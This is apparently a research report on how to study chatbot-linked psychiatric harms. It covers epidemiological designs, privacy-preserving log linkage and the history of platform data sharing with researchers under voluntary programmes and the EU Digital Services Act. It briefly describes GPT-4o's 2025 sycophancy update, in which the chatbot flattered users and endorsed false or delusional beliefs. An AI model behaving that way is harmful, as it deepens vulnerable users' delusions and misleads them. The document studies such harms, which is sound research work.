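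Cohorts are best for fairly common problems, such as poor sleep, low mood or dependence. A cohort of a few thousand people would probably include very few new cases of psychosis.

### Comparing cases with controls

A case-control study starts from the outcome, which makes it much more efficient for rare harms. Researchers first find cases, such as chatbot users whom a hospital has newly diagnosed with psychosis. For each case, they pick controls from the same pool of users, matched on traits such as age and country, who had no such diagnosis when the case was diagnosed. They then look back through both groups' logs over the same period and compare how often a suspected risk factor appears.

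If 60 of 200 people who became psychotic (cases) and 120 of 800 controls had long sessions on most nights, the odds would be 60/140 among cases and 120/680 among controls, an odds ratio of about 2.4. Such sessions would then be clearly more common among cases.

They might still be harmless, mainly because becoming ill may itself change how people use chatbots. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, participants with more depressive symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. The team lists insomnia, anxious rumination and shift work among the possible reasons, and insomnia alone could produce an odds ratio of 2.4.

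Researchers can reduce this problem by ignoring the last months before each diagnosis, but nobody knows exactly when most of these illnesses began. *A plea to stop using the case‐control design in retrospective database studies* recommends designs that control better for such differences, including one that compares each patient with themselves. That advice is sound for questions about cause, but a case-control study would still be an inexpensive way to find which of many suspected features to study further.

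### Comparing people with themselves

The self-controlled case series uses only people who had the outcome. Researchers divide each person's history into risk periods, such as months of heavy chatbot use, and all other time. They then ask whether the outcome happened more often during the risk periods:

rate ratio = (events in risk periods ÷ time in risk periods) / (events at other times ÷ time at other times)

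In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each person had one psychiatric crisis during a year and used a chatbot heavily for three months of that year. If 40 of the crises fell in the months of heavy use, the rate was 40 per 300 person-months, compared with 60 per 900 for the rest of the year. Crises were therefore twice as frequent during heavy use.

Facts about a person that don't change during the year, such as their genes, childhood or sex, can't explain that ratio, even if the researchers don't know them. The method also suits exposures that almost everyone has. *Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella*, a British study of shingles, recommends it when a suitable unexposed group is hard to find, which may soon be the case for chatbot use.

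The main threat to a self-controlled study is anything else that changes at the same time as chatbot use. In a case like that of the woman who believed she could talk to her dead brother, researchers could mistake the effects of lost sleep and stimulants for effects of the chatbot unless they had weekly data on both. Their result would also be wrong if early mania had caused the heavy use.

A crisis can also alter later use. If a hospital takes away a patient's phone, the following weeks count as time with neither heavy use nor a new crisis, which makes heavy use look more dangerous than it was. Vaccine researchers have a similar problem, because a bad reaction may rule out the next dose. *Postmarketing active surveillance of myocarditis and pericarditis following vaccination*, an Italian study of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines, used a version of the method adapted to this problem.

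Takeuchi, Shinozaki and Matsuyama (2018), in *A comparison of estimators from self-controlled case series*, examined other possible sources of bias, including general time trends and risk periods of the wrong length. Both are serious concerns here because chatbot use is growing and nobody knows whether harm follows it within days or only after months.

### Before and after a model change

When a company changes its model, millions of users get a different chatbot on a date they did not choose. The timing doesn't depend on their moods or sleep, so studying the change avoids much of the trouble with the other designs.

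OpenAI's sycophancy update is the best-known example. The company rolled out the new GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. Late on 27 April it changed the system instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on 28 April it started returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update, so users could not change their behaviour in advance.

Researchers would first choose an outcome that they can measure daily, such as the share of replies that endorse a false belief, or the share of users who are still chatting at 3 a.m. They would plot it for weeks before and after the change and fit a model such as

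*Y*<sub>t</sub> = *a* + *bt* + *cD*<sub>t</sub> + *d*(*t* − *T*)*D*<sub>t</sub> + error

Here *Y*<sub>t</sub> is the outcome on day *t*, *T* is the day of the change, and *D*<sub>t</sub> is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. *b* is the existing trend, *c* is the immediate jump, and *d* is any change in the trend afterwards. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used this approach on posts in a Reddit group for people with AI partners, around the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It could study only what people chose to post, whereas company logs would cover users who said nothing in public.

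The main risk is that something else changed at about the same time, as ChatGPT's memory did that April. But the update also has an end date, so if an outcome rose on 24–25 April and fell again on 28–29 April, any other explanation would have to fit both dates. Researchers still couldn't tell which part of the update was responsible, because it combined a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data.

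Independent researchers could also compare groups of users. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 29 April that the reversal was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones. The two groups therefore had different models for a few hours. OpenAI's A/B test, which tried the update on a small number of users before launch, would allow a better comparison because such tests normally assign people to the old or new version at random. The company looked at ratings, preferences and usage, and the results seemed good. Researchers could check how often the chatbot endorsed false beliefs in each test group.

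Four or five days is far too short to study psychosis, though. Among the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, the median duration of chatbot use was 12 months in those that gave one. The update is better suited to measuring changes in replies, session length and late-night use. Longer-lasting changes, such as the replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 as the default in August 2025, leave more time for illness to appear. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users after a backlash, so which model people had at that point depended partly on whether they paid.

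### Linking logs to health outcomes

All four designs depend on knowing who became ill, which is hard to tell from text. Sehgal and colleagues tried to predict from people's messages which participants had moderate or worse depressive symptoms. Their best model scored 0.591, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At its standard setting, it missed about half of the people with these symptoms, and only 34% of the people it flagged had them, compared with 25% of the whole sample.

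Clinicians also find it hard to judge a person's state of mind from their words alone. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues point out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least. They want researchers to ask people to donate their transcripts, then link the transcripts to records of hospital admissions, detentions under mental health law, medication changes and self-harm. Researchers could then also see what happened to users who stopped writing.

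In a before-and-after study of health records, notes that mention chatbots could become more common because staff are more aware of the issue, as Østergaard suspects is happening in Denmark. That increase could be mistaken for the effect of a new model. Admissions and deaths are more reliable outcomes to measure, because hospitals record them whether or not anyone asks about AI.

Linking chat logs to health records causes a serious loss of privacy, even with permission from the people concerned. Someone must handle details that identify the person in both records to match them. The linked records also make the person easier to recognise, since an admission date and a few remarks about work or family may point to only one patient. A leak would reveal both the diagnosis and the private conversations.

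Researchers can reduce the intrusion on privacy by asking for less data. An independent body could match the identities, replace them with a random code and pass on only the coded data, so that the chatbot company never learns who was in hospital and the hospital never sees the chats. Many studies would need only the month of a first admission from the medical record. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues also call for strict access controls and secure research environments, which are controlled computer systems that don't allow data to be taken out. Surveys are a less intrusive way to study common problems such as low mood, but they depend on unwell people continuing to answer.

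### Finding rare cases

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 weekly users would contain about seven people with such signs. If researchers found exactly seven, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from roughly 0.03% to 0.14%. Seven people are also far too few to compare by age, diagnosis or model version.

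A random sample of one million people would contain about 700 flagged people, with an interval of roughly 650 to 750. That is plenty for research, but it would mean collecting the private conversations of more than 999,000 other people.

Oversampling solves much of this problem. The company's system sorts the million users into flagged and unflagged groups. Researchers take all 700 flagged users and a random 2,000 of the others, and clinicians review those 2,700 users' logs. The study includes as many flagged users as the sample of a million, plus a comparison group, and exposes far fewer people's conversations.

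The mixture no longer resembles the population, so each person needs a weight, which is 1 divided by their chance of selection. The confirmed cases here are invented for illustration:

| Group | Users | Logs reviewed | Weight | Confirmed cases | Estimated cases among all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 | 700 | 1 | 420 | 420 |
| Not flagged | 999,300 | 2,000 | about 500 | 1 | about 500 |
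| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,700 | | 421 | about 920 |

Without weights, researchers would estimate that 421 of 2,700 users, or 15.6%, were psychotic or manic. With weights, they would estimate 920 in a million, or 0.092%. This is higher than the automated system's 0.07% because the system missed some people, which researchers could discover only by reviewing unflagged users.

But more than half of the estimate depends on a single person. With one case found among 2,000, the number of missed cases in the million could plausibly be anywhere from about a dozen to 2,800. Oversampling is therefore much better for comparing cases with non-cases than for counting cases.

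Researchers could improve the count by sampling more heavily among users who scored just below the cutoff, because missed cases are probably concentrated there. If they reviewed one in ten of those users, each missed case they found would represent 10 people instead of 500. They would need the company to share users' scores, not just a list of who was flagged.

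## What happened when social media companies shared data by choice?

Most of these study designs depend on a company's cooperation. Social media companies hold similar records and have received similar requests for more than a decade, and several voluntarily agreed to share data. The data researchers received is the best available guide to what they could expect from a chatbot company that volunteered its logs.

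### Why the companies are cautious

The best-known privacy scandal in social media began when Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, made a personality quiz for Facebook that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect data about their users' friends, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people. He broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

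The story became a scandal in March 2018. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a new privacy order. A company that shares data with researchers gains little if the research goes well, but it can expect fines and terrible publicity if the data leak.

Facebook responded by sharply restricting its main application programming interface (API), which outside programs use to request the company's data. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a severe blow to social media research because it left almost no permitted way to collect Facebook data systematically.

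### Social Science One

In April 2018, Facebook announced a plan for independent research on social media and elections, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook receives deadline to provide researchers with data* (2019). Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One to act as an intermediary between the company and researchers. Facebook would supply the data, eight philanthropic organisations would fund the work, and the Social Science Research Council, a US non-profit, would organise the review of research proposals.

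In July 2018 Facebook promised to share a large dataset about the web links that people posted and read on its site, and scholars applied for grants relying on this promise. But *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (2019) reported that the 83 funded scholars could use only part of the promised data, and that some could not complete their approved projects at all. Facebook could not say when the rest would arrive. The funders recommended winding the project down if Facebook did not deliver the data by 30 September 2019.

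The delay was mainly due to privacy concerns. Facebook and Social Science One had chosen differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to each count so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's action is in it. Social Science One conceded that the tools for this had taken longer to build than expected. According to Poynter (2019), Facebook released a smaller dataset in mid-September, containing 544 million values about how often people had publicly shared about 32 million links.

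That was not enough, and the funders withdrew. Facebook and Social Science One had already thanked them in a joint statement for their work over a "planned one year term". In December, Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* (2019) was much blunter, saying that after 18 months Facebook had not provided "anything approaching adequate data access". Its signatories included King and Persily, who had negotiated the arrangement.

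The full dataset arrived in February 2020, nearly two years after the first announcement. King and Persily report in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that it contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links, over 18,000 times as many values as the interim release. Nayak (2020) announced for Facebook in *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research* that 60 researchers at 30 universities would receive it.

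Opinions of the data differed widely. Other researchers went on to publish papers based on the dataset, so the blog Political Data Science (2020) seems too harsh in calling it "more or less useless" because of the noise. Noise does little damage to a count in the millions, such as the total views of a popular news story, but much more to small counts, which is a serious problem for anyone studying rare harms.

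In 2021, researchers discovered a worse problem, that the data left out a large share of US users. Accounts of the error differ. Mimizuka and colleagues write that half of the dataset was missing because of production errors. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) write that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. According to press reports at the time, Facebook had instead left out the users whose politics it could not detect. If the press reports are right, anyone using the US data was unknowingly studying an unusually political half of US users.

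Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that nothing indicates Facebook did this on purpose. But several papers had already used the data, which researchers had no routine way to check. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the gap only because he compared the dataset with a report that Facebook had published for other reasons. He had also signed the December 2019 statement by de Vreese, Bastos and colleagues (2019), which called for independent auditors to verify the companies' data, but nobody had acted on that suggestion.

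Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, kept the programme going. Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* (2025) still offers the link data, extended to October 2022, and Social Science One still handles applications. But the data arrived late and with a major error, and even without those problems, researchers would have had only aggregate access. They could learn how many people in an age group had viewed a link, but could not follow one person over time.

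### The NYU Ad Observatory

Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory collected their own data rather than waiting for Facebook to share it. They asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them and information about why they had been targeted. This was a form of data donation, much like users giving researchers their chatbot logs.

In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It argued that they were collecting data without authorisation and that it had to protect users' privacy under its order from the FTC. The FTC rejected that reading within days. Its acting head of consumer protection wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. (Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Facebook sued the Ad Observatory, but it threatened legal action and then disabled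 the accounts.)

Facebook was able to shut the researchers out even though the volunteers had chosen to share what they saw. The studies of delusional spirals relied on people exporting their own chat histories, and a chatbot company could similarly remove the export button, restrict what the export includes or forbid researchers to collect the files.

### Twitter, Reddit and CrowdTangle

Until 2023, Twitter was probably the most generous of the large platforms. Its API was free, and verified academics could apply for extra access. The company ended free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought it. Mimizuka and colleagues give the new prices as $100 a month for 10,000 tweets and $5,000 a month for one million. At the higher rate, a study of 10 million tweets would take ten months and cost $50,000. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the company, now called X, told some researchers to delete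 all the data they had or pay $42,000 a month.

Reddit restricted its free access the same year. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram. CrowdTangle mostly covered pages and groups with more than 25,000 followers, but many projects depended on it.

Mimizuka and colleagues attribute much of this retreat to the rise of large language models, because platforms that once gave posts away could now sell them as training data. This is a legitimate business reason, but it has nothing to do with privacy, since charging a university half a cent for a tweet does not make the tweet safer to share.

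None of these companies had promised to keep its data service running. If chatbot companies shared data on the same terms, a researcher who planned to follow users for a year, or to study harms that appear only after months, would run a considerable risk of losing access before the study ended.

### What the replacements leave out

Meta now offers researchers the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts, and TikTok has its own research API. The companies also use these tools to meet a legal duty in the European Union. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much of the content that users see is available to researchers through these tools.

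Bekavac and Mayer ran two fake accounts, one on Instagram and one on TikTok, which mainly engaged with political posts. They collected everything in the Instagram account's Explore feed from July to November 2024, around the US presidential election, and did the same with the TikTok account's feed in January and February 2025, before the German election. They then looked for the posts they had collected, over 4,000 in total, through the platforms' official tools. About 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts were available.

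The Instagram figure is out of date. It reflects a rule that researchers could have full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and Meta has since lowered that limit twice. Bekavac and Mayer calculated what each limit would exclude from their sample:

| Minimum number of followers | When Meta introduced it | Share of Instagram posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before November 2024 | 49.35% |
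| 1,000 | 11 November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | 10 November 2025 | 2.47% |

This is a big improvement, and Meta deserves credit for it. But Meta controlled the limit, and because it changed the limit, two research teams who used the library a year apart could have reached different conclusions about the same election.

Most of the TikTok posts that Bekavac and Mayer could not retrieve may no longer have been public. They could not retrieve 25% of the posts, and when they checked the app on 4 March 2025, 23.3% had disappeared from public view. Some users had deleted their posts or made their accounts private, and TikTok had removed other posts. Only 53.57% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79.15% of the rest.

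Both companies also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available. Respecting a person's decision to delete something is reasonable, but the most harmful material is often the first to disappear, so researchers are left with milder material than users saw. The same would happen with chatbot logs if people who had been through a delusional episode tended to delete their conversations afterwards, out of embarrassment or on a clinician's advice.

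The tools also omit much of the information attached to each post. For one Instagram post, the user's browser received 236 pieces of data and the Content Library supplied 100. A July 2023 comparison for TikTok found 186 and 32. A single post and a three-year-old comparison are weak evidence for exact percentages, but the type of data missing matters more. Judging by their names, some omitted fields record whether the platform had added a warning, checked a claim or shown the post to fewer people. The equivalents in a chatbot log are moderation scores and safety interventions.

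### The 2020 election studies

Meta's most ambitious collaboration examined how Facebook and Instagram affected people's politics during the 2020 US election. Academics worked with Meta's researchers on experiments that changed what consenting users saw. One experiment replaced the usual feed, ordered by an algorithm, with a chronological one. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Meta placed the data behind the papers in an archive at the University of Michigan, where other researchers can check the results.

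The academics had considerable protection. They took no pay from Meta, had the final say over the analysis and the text, and published their plans in advance. Meta could not block a paper because it disliked the findings. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta had to approve every experimental design, that the two lead academics already had ties to the company, and that those two could recruit only researchers who had taken part in Social Science One.

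The project also had an outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He considered the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. The academics could answer questions honestly, but only those Meta had allowed. Meta also did not have to repeat the project, and Mimizuka and colleagues found no later one with comparable arrangements.

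Researchers then disputed what the experiments had measured. During the study period, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content in people's feeds. The paper on the feed experiment did not mention them, so its reviewers could not take them into account. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the temporary measures to fitting air filters on factories only while someone measures the pollution.

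The comparison is unfair if it implies that Meta did this to influence the study. The company had an obvious reason to act against harmful content around a tense election, and it publicly announced some of its emergency steps at the time. But the criticism is right that an experiment comparing a chronological feed with an unusually clean algorithmic one can't show what the ordinary algorithm does. The academics' control over their analysis didn't solve this problem, because the important change took place in Meta's systems.

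Bak-Coleman and colleagues also make a weaker complaint, about statistical significance. They note that one of the studies found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a *p*-value of 0.015, which rose to a non-significant 0.076 after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Meta's researchers had used a looser standard of 0.1 when they reported benefits to well-being. This inconsistency is a good reason to distrust the looser standard, but it doesn't justify dropping the correction, which protects against false alarms when a study tests many outcomes.

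An undisclosed change to the model would damage a chatbot study at least as much. For example, an experiment that ran during OpenAI's sycophancy update would have combined results from several versions of the chatbot.

### The Instagram well-being pilot

The closest precedent for sharing chatbot logs is a pilot that Meta runs with the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit that promotes transparent research. The pilot links individual people's Instagram records to surveys to study the mental health of teenagers and young adults. It was announced in January 2024, according to PopCenters' *RFP for Instagram Data Access Pilot* (2024). In the Center for Open Science's *Meta Partners with COS to Share Data to Study Well-being Topics*, a Meta vice president hoped that the two-year pilot would "provide a model for other companies".

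The selection process is the best part. An editorial board of academics scored one-page proposals without knowing who had written them. If too many were good enough, the Center for Open Science would choose among them by lottery. Meta had no part in the choice. It did review the data each team requested, but without seeing the researchers' names or hypotheses, so it could not easily refuse data to a critic.

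The chosen teams then write a Registered Report, a paper whose methods peer reviewers assess before anyone collects data. The journal agrees at that stage to publish the results whatever they are, which makes it much harder for a company or a researcher to bury an unwelcome finding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that a company could look at its own data privately before deciding whether to take part. That is possible in principle, but here the academics proposed the questions, and Meta did not know them when it decided what data to offer.

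Participants consent to the study, consent separately to Meta sharing their data, and then log in to Instagram to authorise it. For anyone aged 13 to 17, a parent must consent first. The researchers receive the data about 45 days after collection ends, and can use it only inside a secure research environment run by CASD, a French data centre. They can bring in their survey results and link them to the Instagram records by a code number, so they don't need participants' account names.

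The terms for the data themselves are less generous. Meta's *User Guide for the Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* (2026) lists what teams can request, and most of it is about timing. The table shows the main restrictions and how each would affect a study of chatbot logs.

| Restriction in the Instagram pilot | Effect of the same restriction on a chatbot study |
|---|---|
| Researchers receive the times of posts, comments and direct messages, but not the words or pictures | They could study late-night use, but not who first suggested a delusional belief |
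| Each consent covers at most 30 days | They would need repeated consent to see how a spiral develops over months |
| Meta supplies no age, sex or other demographic data | They would need a survey to find out who is vulnerable |
| Meta drops accounts that users delete or deactivate before delivery | They would lose people who quit after a crisis |
| Other researchers may use the data only to reproduce the published results, at most three times per study | A second team could not test a different explanation with the same data |

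The ban on sharing content is the most damaging restriction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite internal Meta research which found that 10.5% of the content in the feeds of teenagers with body image problems was related to eating disorders, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The pilot's researchers cannot repeat that analysis, because they would know when a teenager looked at a post but not what the post showed. They could ask participants to donate the content separately, but that would remove much of the advantage of working with Meta.

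The 30-day limit could also ruin a long study, because collecting a year of data would take one initial consent and 12 renewals. If 90% of the remaining participants agreed to each renewal, only 28% of the original participants would still be in the study at the end. Asking people again respects their right to change their minds, but it makes drop-out, already a problem in cohort studies, much worse.

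Meta can also refuse to provide additional data for reasons that include trade secrets and possible effects on its operations. The teams receive no research funding from Meta or the Center for Open Science. The guide requires a parent to consent before the teenager does, but according to a later passage, Meta discards teenagers whose parent did not consent *after* them. This is presumably a drafting error. Applied literally, it would remove every teenager who had followed the rules.

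So far the pilot has produced little that outsiders can use. The organisers expected to accept five to seven proposals, but Center for Open Science's *Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* lists four studies, at Stanford, Carleton, Princeton and the University of Adelaide, and no results. Almost three years after the announcement, none of the four appears to have published findings. Careful review explains some of the delay, and Center for Open Science's *Frequently Asked Questions* allowed 12 months for collecting the data, analysing them and publishing. But chatbot companies replace their models every few months, so at this pace researchers would be publishing results about models that are no longer available.

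### Which privacy reasons held up?

One danger exposed by the Cambridge Analytica scandal was that an app could collect data about people who had never agreed to it. This is still a good reason for caution with Instagram messages, since every conversation includes at least one other person.

Masiello (2025), in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, argues that chatbot records avoid this problem because they "do not implicate anyone else". Masiello's firm advises several AI companies, though this argument favours more openness. The argument is partly right. Chatbot logs contain no messages from friends who did not consent, so Meta's reason for withholding all text is much weaker for chatbots. But users also write about their relatives and friends, whose privacy still needs protection.

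The other danger was that Kogan held a copy of the data, so Facebook could not stop him from passing it on. A secure research environment removes most of this risk, because researchers can take out only results that someone has checked. The technology is well established, and CASD, which Meta chose for the pilot, has hosted more than 1,500 projects. Fear of another Cambridge Analytica is a good reason not to send universities copies of the data, but it does not justify refusing all record-level access.

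Facebook's use of differential privacy was defensible, since a dataset about what billions of people read could expose someone's politics or religion. But the company's position was weaker because, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, it gave private companies less restricted data for free while citing privacy to limit what academics could have.

Other privacy arguments were weaker. Facebook cited a privacy order to justify its action against the Ad Observatory, but the regulator that had issued the order rejected that argument. Twitter and Reddit restricted access to public posts, but lifted the restrictions for customers who paid. Information about whether a platform had labelled a post or limited its reach mainly concerns the platform's own conduct, and the company already sends much of it to users' browsers. Privacy also had nothing to do with the missing US users or the undisclosed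 changes to the feed.

Programmes that researchers designed together with a company did achieve things that outsiders could not have done alone, including large experiments on real feeds. The recurring weakness was that the company could set the terms, change them or stop, and nobody could make it do otherwise. British parliamentary committees reached much the same view, according to Smart Data Research UK's *Social Platforms Data Access* (2026), which describes researchers as dependent on "limited, discretionary access". Each failure points to something that a programme for chatbot logs would need from the start:

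| What went wrong | What a chatbot programme would need |
|---|---|
| Facebook promised data before it had a safe way to release them, and scholars waited nearly two years | A working sample of the data before anyone awards grants, and a delivery date with a penalty for missing it |
| Noise made the link data a poor source for rare events | A privacy method that researchers have tested on their actual questions |
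| Facebook's data left out many US users, and papers appeared before anyone noticed | An independent auditor who compares the data with the company's own totals |
| Facebook disabled the Ad Observatory researchers' accounts | A written promise not to punish researchers who collect data with users' consent |
| Twitter, Reddit and Meta ended or restricted access that projects relied on | A commitment to maintain access until approved studies finish |
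| Meta's follower limits hid up to half of the posts in one test | A published list of exclusions, with the number of records that each one removes |
| Deleted posts disappeared from the research data | A count of deleted records by date and type, even where the content has to go |
| Research tools omitted signs of the platforms' own interventions | Moderation scores and safety interventions in every record |
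| Meta had to approve the designs of the 2020 election studies | An outside body that approves the questions and the researchers |
| Meta changed the feed during an experiment, and the paper did not mention it | A dated log of every change to the model, its instructions and its safeguards |
| The Instagram pilot withheld all content | The text of both sides of the conversation, inside a secure research environment |
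| The Instagram pilot limited each consent to 30 days | Consent that can cover a year or more, with an easy way to withdraw |
| The Instagram pilot has published no findings after almost three years | Independent funding, and a review process fast enough to keep up with new models |

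## What has a legal right of access delivered?

Social media companies that shared data voluntarily could change the terms or stop at any time. The European Union has tried to prevent this with the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services. Article 40 requires the largest platforms and search engines to give data to researchers who meet certain conditions, whether or not the company likes the research.

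So far researchers have obtained very little non-public data through a legal right of access, and possibly none. But on 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, brought ChatGPT under the rules that grant this right. From about January 2027, researchers will have a legal route to request OpenAI's data, although nobody yet knows whether that includes ordinary conversations.

### How Article 40 works

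Article 40 applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population. A designated company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, reduce them, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission can fine a company that fails to comply up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

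Researchers can ask for two kinds of data, under different rules:

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Data that anyone can see on the service | Non-public data |
| Who may apply | Researchers with or without an institution | Researchers at a research organisation |
| Who decides | The company | A national regulator |
| In use since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Private conversations are not public data, so anyone who wants to study them needs Article 40(4). Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, sets out seven things that applicants must demonstrate:

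1. They belong to a research organisation. This can be a civil society group, if it does scientific research in the public interest.
2. They are independent of commercial interests. Disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough.
3. They have disclosed who funds the research.
4. They can keep the data secure and confidential, and protect personal data.
5. They need the data for the periods they request, and the request is proportionate to the purpose.
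6. The research will help people understand systemic risks in the EU and assess what companies do about them.
7. They will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

The second condition could be a problem for some of the researchers best qualified to apply. The Stanford-led team that studied delusional spirals, for example, accepted computing credits and a gift from OpenAI.

Researchers apply through an EU website, with a separate application for each service. They can send it directly to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, which makes the decision, or to the regulator in their own country, which makes a first assessment and forwards it. The deciding regulator is usually Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025).

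The regulator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to reach a decision, but it can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", a formal demand for specified data from a specified date. If it rejects the application, it must tell the researchers why.

The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue either that it doesn't have access to the data or that sharing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that commercial concerns should normally lead to more secure access, not to an automatic refusal. The company can also propose mediation, but the regulator makes the final decision on any changes.

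The regulator also decides how the researchers will work with the data. It can have the company send them files or limit them to using the data inside a secure research environment.

On paper, these rules correct several failures of the voluntary programmes. The company doesn't choose the researchers or their questions, and it must supply the documents needed to understand the data, including records of changes. But researchers can't show the data to peer reviewers or reuse them in a second project, and a colleague who joins later needs a new application. If a company left out users by mistake, as Facebook did, outsiders would again struggle to notice.

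### The first applications

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe one of the first attempts to get data under Article 40. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid political content on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for non-public data, such as posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines, and for public posts that TikTok's research tool had failed to supply. The team was better prepared than most applicants because two of its members had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work.

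Researchers applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened. On 19 February 2026, Coimisiún na Meán told them they had not met five of the seven conditions.

The first failure was proof of employment. The researchers worked full-time at universities, but their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says the regulator assesses documents only in English or Irish. The regulator also wanted more detail about the team's commercial independence, its data security, its reasons for needing the data and time periods, and what it could publish without exposing personal data. The only two conditions the team does not list as failures are the disclosure of funding and the link to a systemic risk, so the regulator apparently accepted the subject of the research.

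Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, when it was a legal procedure whose outcome a company could challenge in court. They advise others to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This is sensible, but few researchers have ready access to all those people. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem. Researchers often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the long work of applying for data.

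Other applicants have not done much better. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, with AI features among the topics. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official who said that no researcher had yet obtained access, though regulators were getting closer to granting it.

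Germany's regulator had forwarded three applications to Ireland by June, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026). Ireland had rejected one, and the other two were still open. Six more applicants had withdrawn because public data was enough for them. At around the same time, Ireland had yet to issue its first reasoned request, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

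Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, gave the most recent report in a conference talk on 16 September 2026, ten and a half months after the website opened. She said that regulators put applicants through several rounds of questions and had not approved anyone yet, according to Bruns's notes on the talk, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) contradict this in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They wrote on 4 September that the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch had announced that it was requesting these data to find out how many people still visit websites after a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken the request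 for an approval, or Weller may have missed a recent decision. The regulator must publish an overview of each reasoned request, which should show who is right.

Even if AlgorithmWatch does have access, its case is weak evidence that researchers could get chat logs. Counts of clicks on news sites are far less sensitive than a person's messages about suicide, and a regulator could approve access to click counts without worrying much about the risks of sharing such messages.

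### Enforcement so far

The Commission has punished a company for obstructing researchers, but the case concerned access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researcher access (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

X handled researchers' requests for access poorly. For the first five months of its legal duty, it had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it approved 4.7% of applications. Three employees worked on them part-time, and X sometimes took more than a month to reply to researchers while demanding answers from them within two weeks. The Commission also ruled that X could not reject researchers for having no institution or living outside the EU, or forbid qualified researchers to scrape public data (collect it automatically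 from the website).

X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, and in late April it submitted a plan for improving access. In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok gave researchers inadequate access to public data. The companies can answer these formal accusations before any final decision. The online marketplace AliExpress avoided a similar outcome by making binding commitments.

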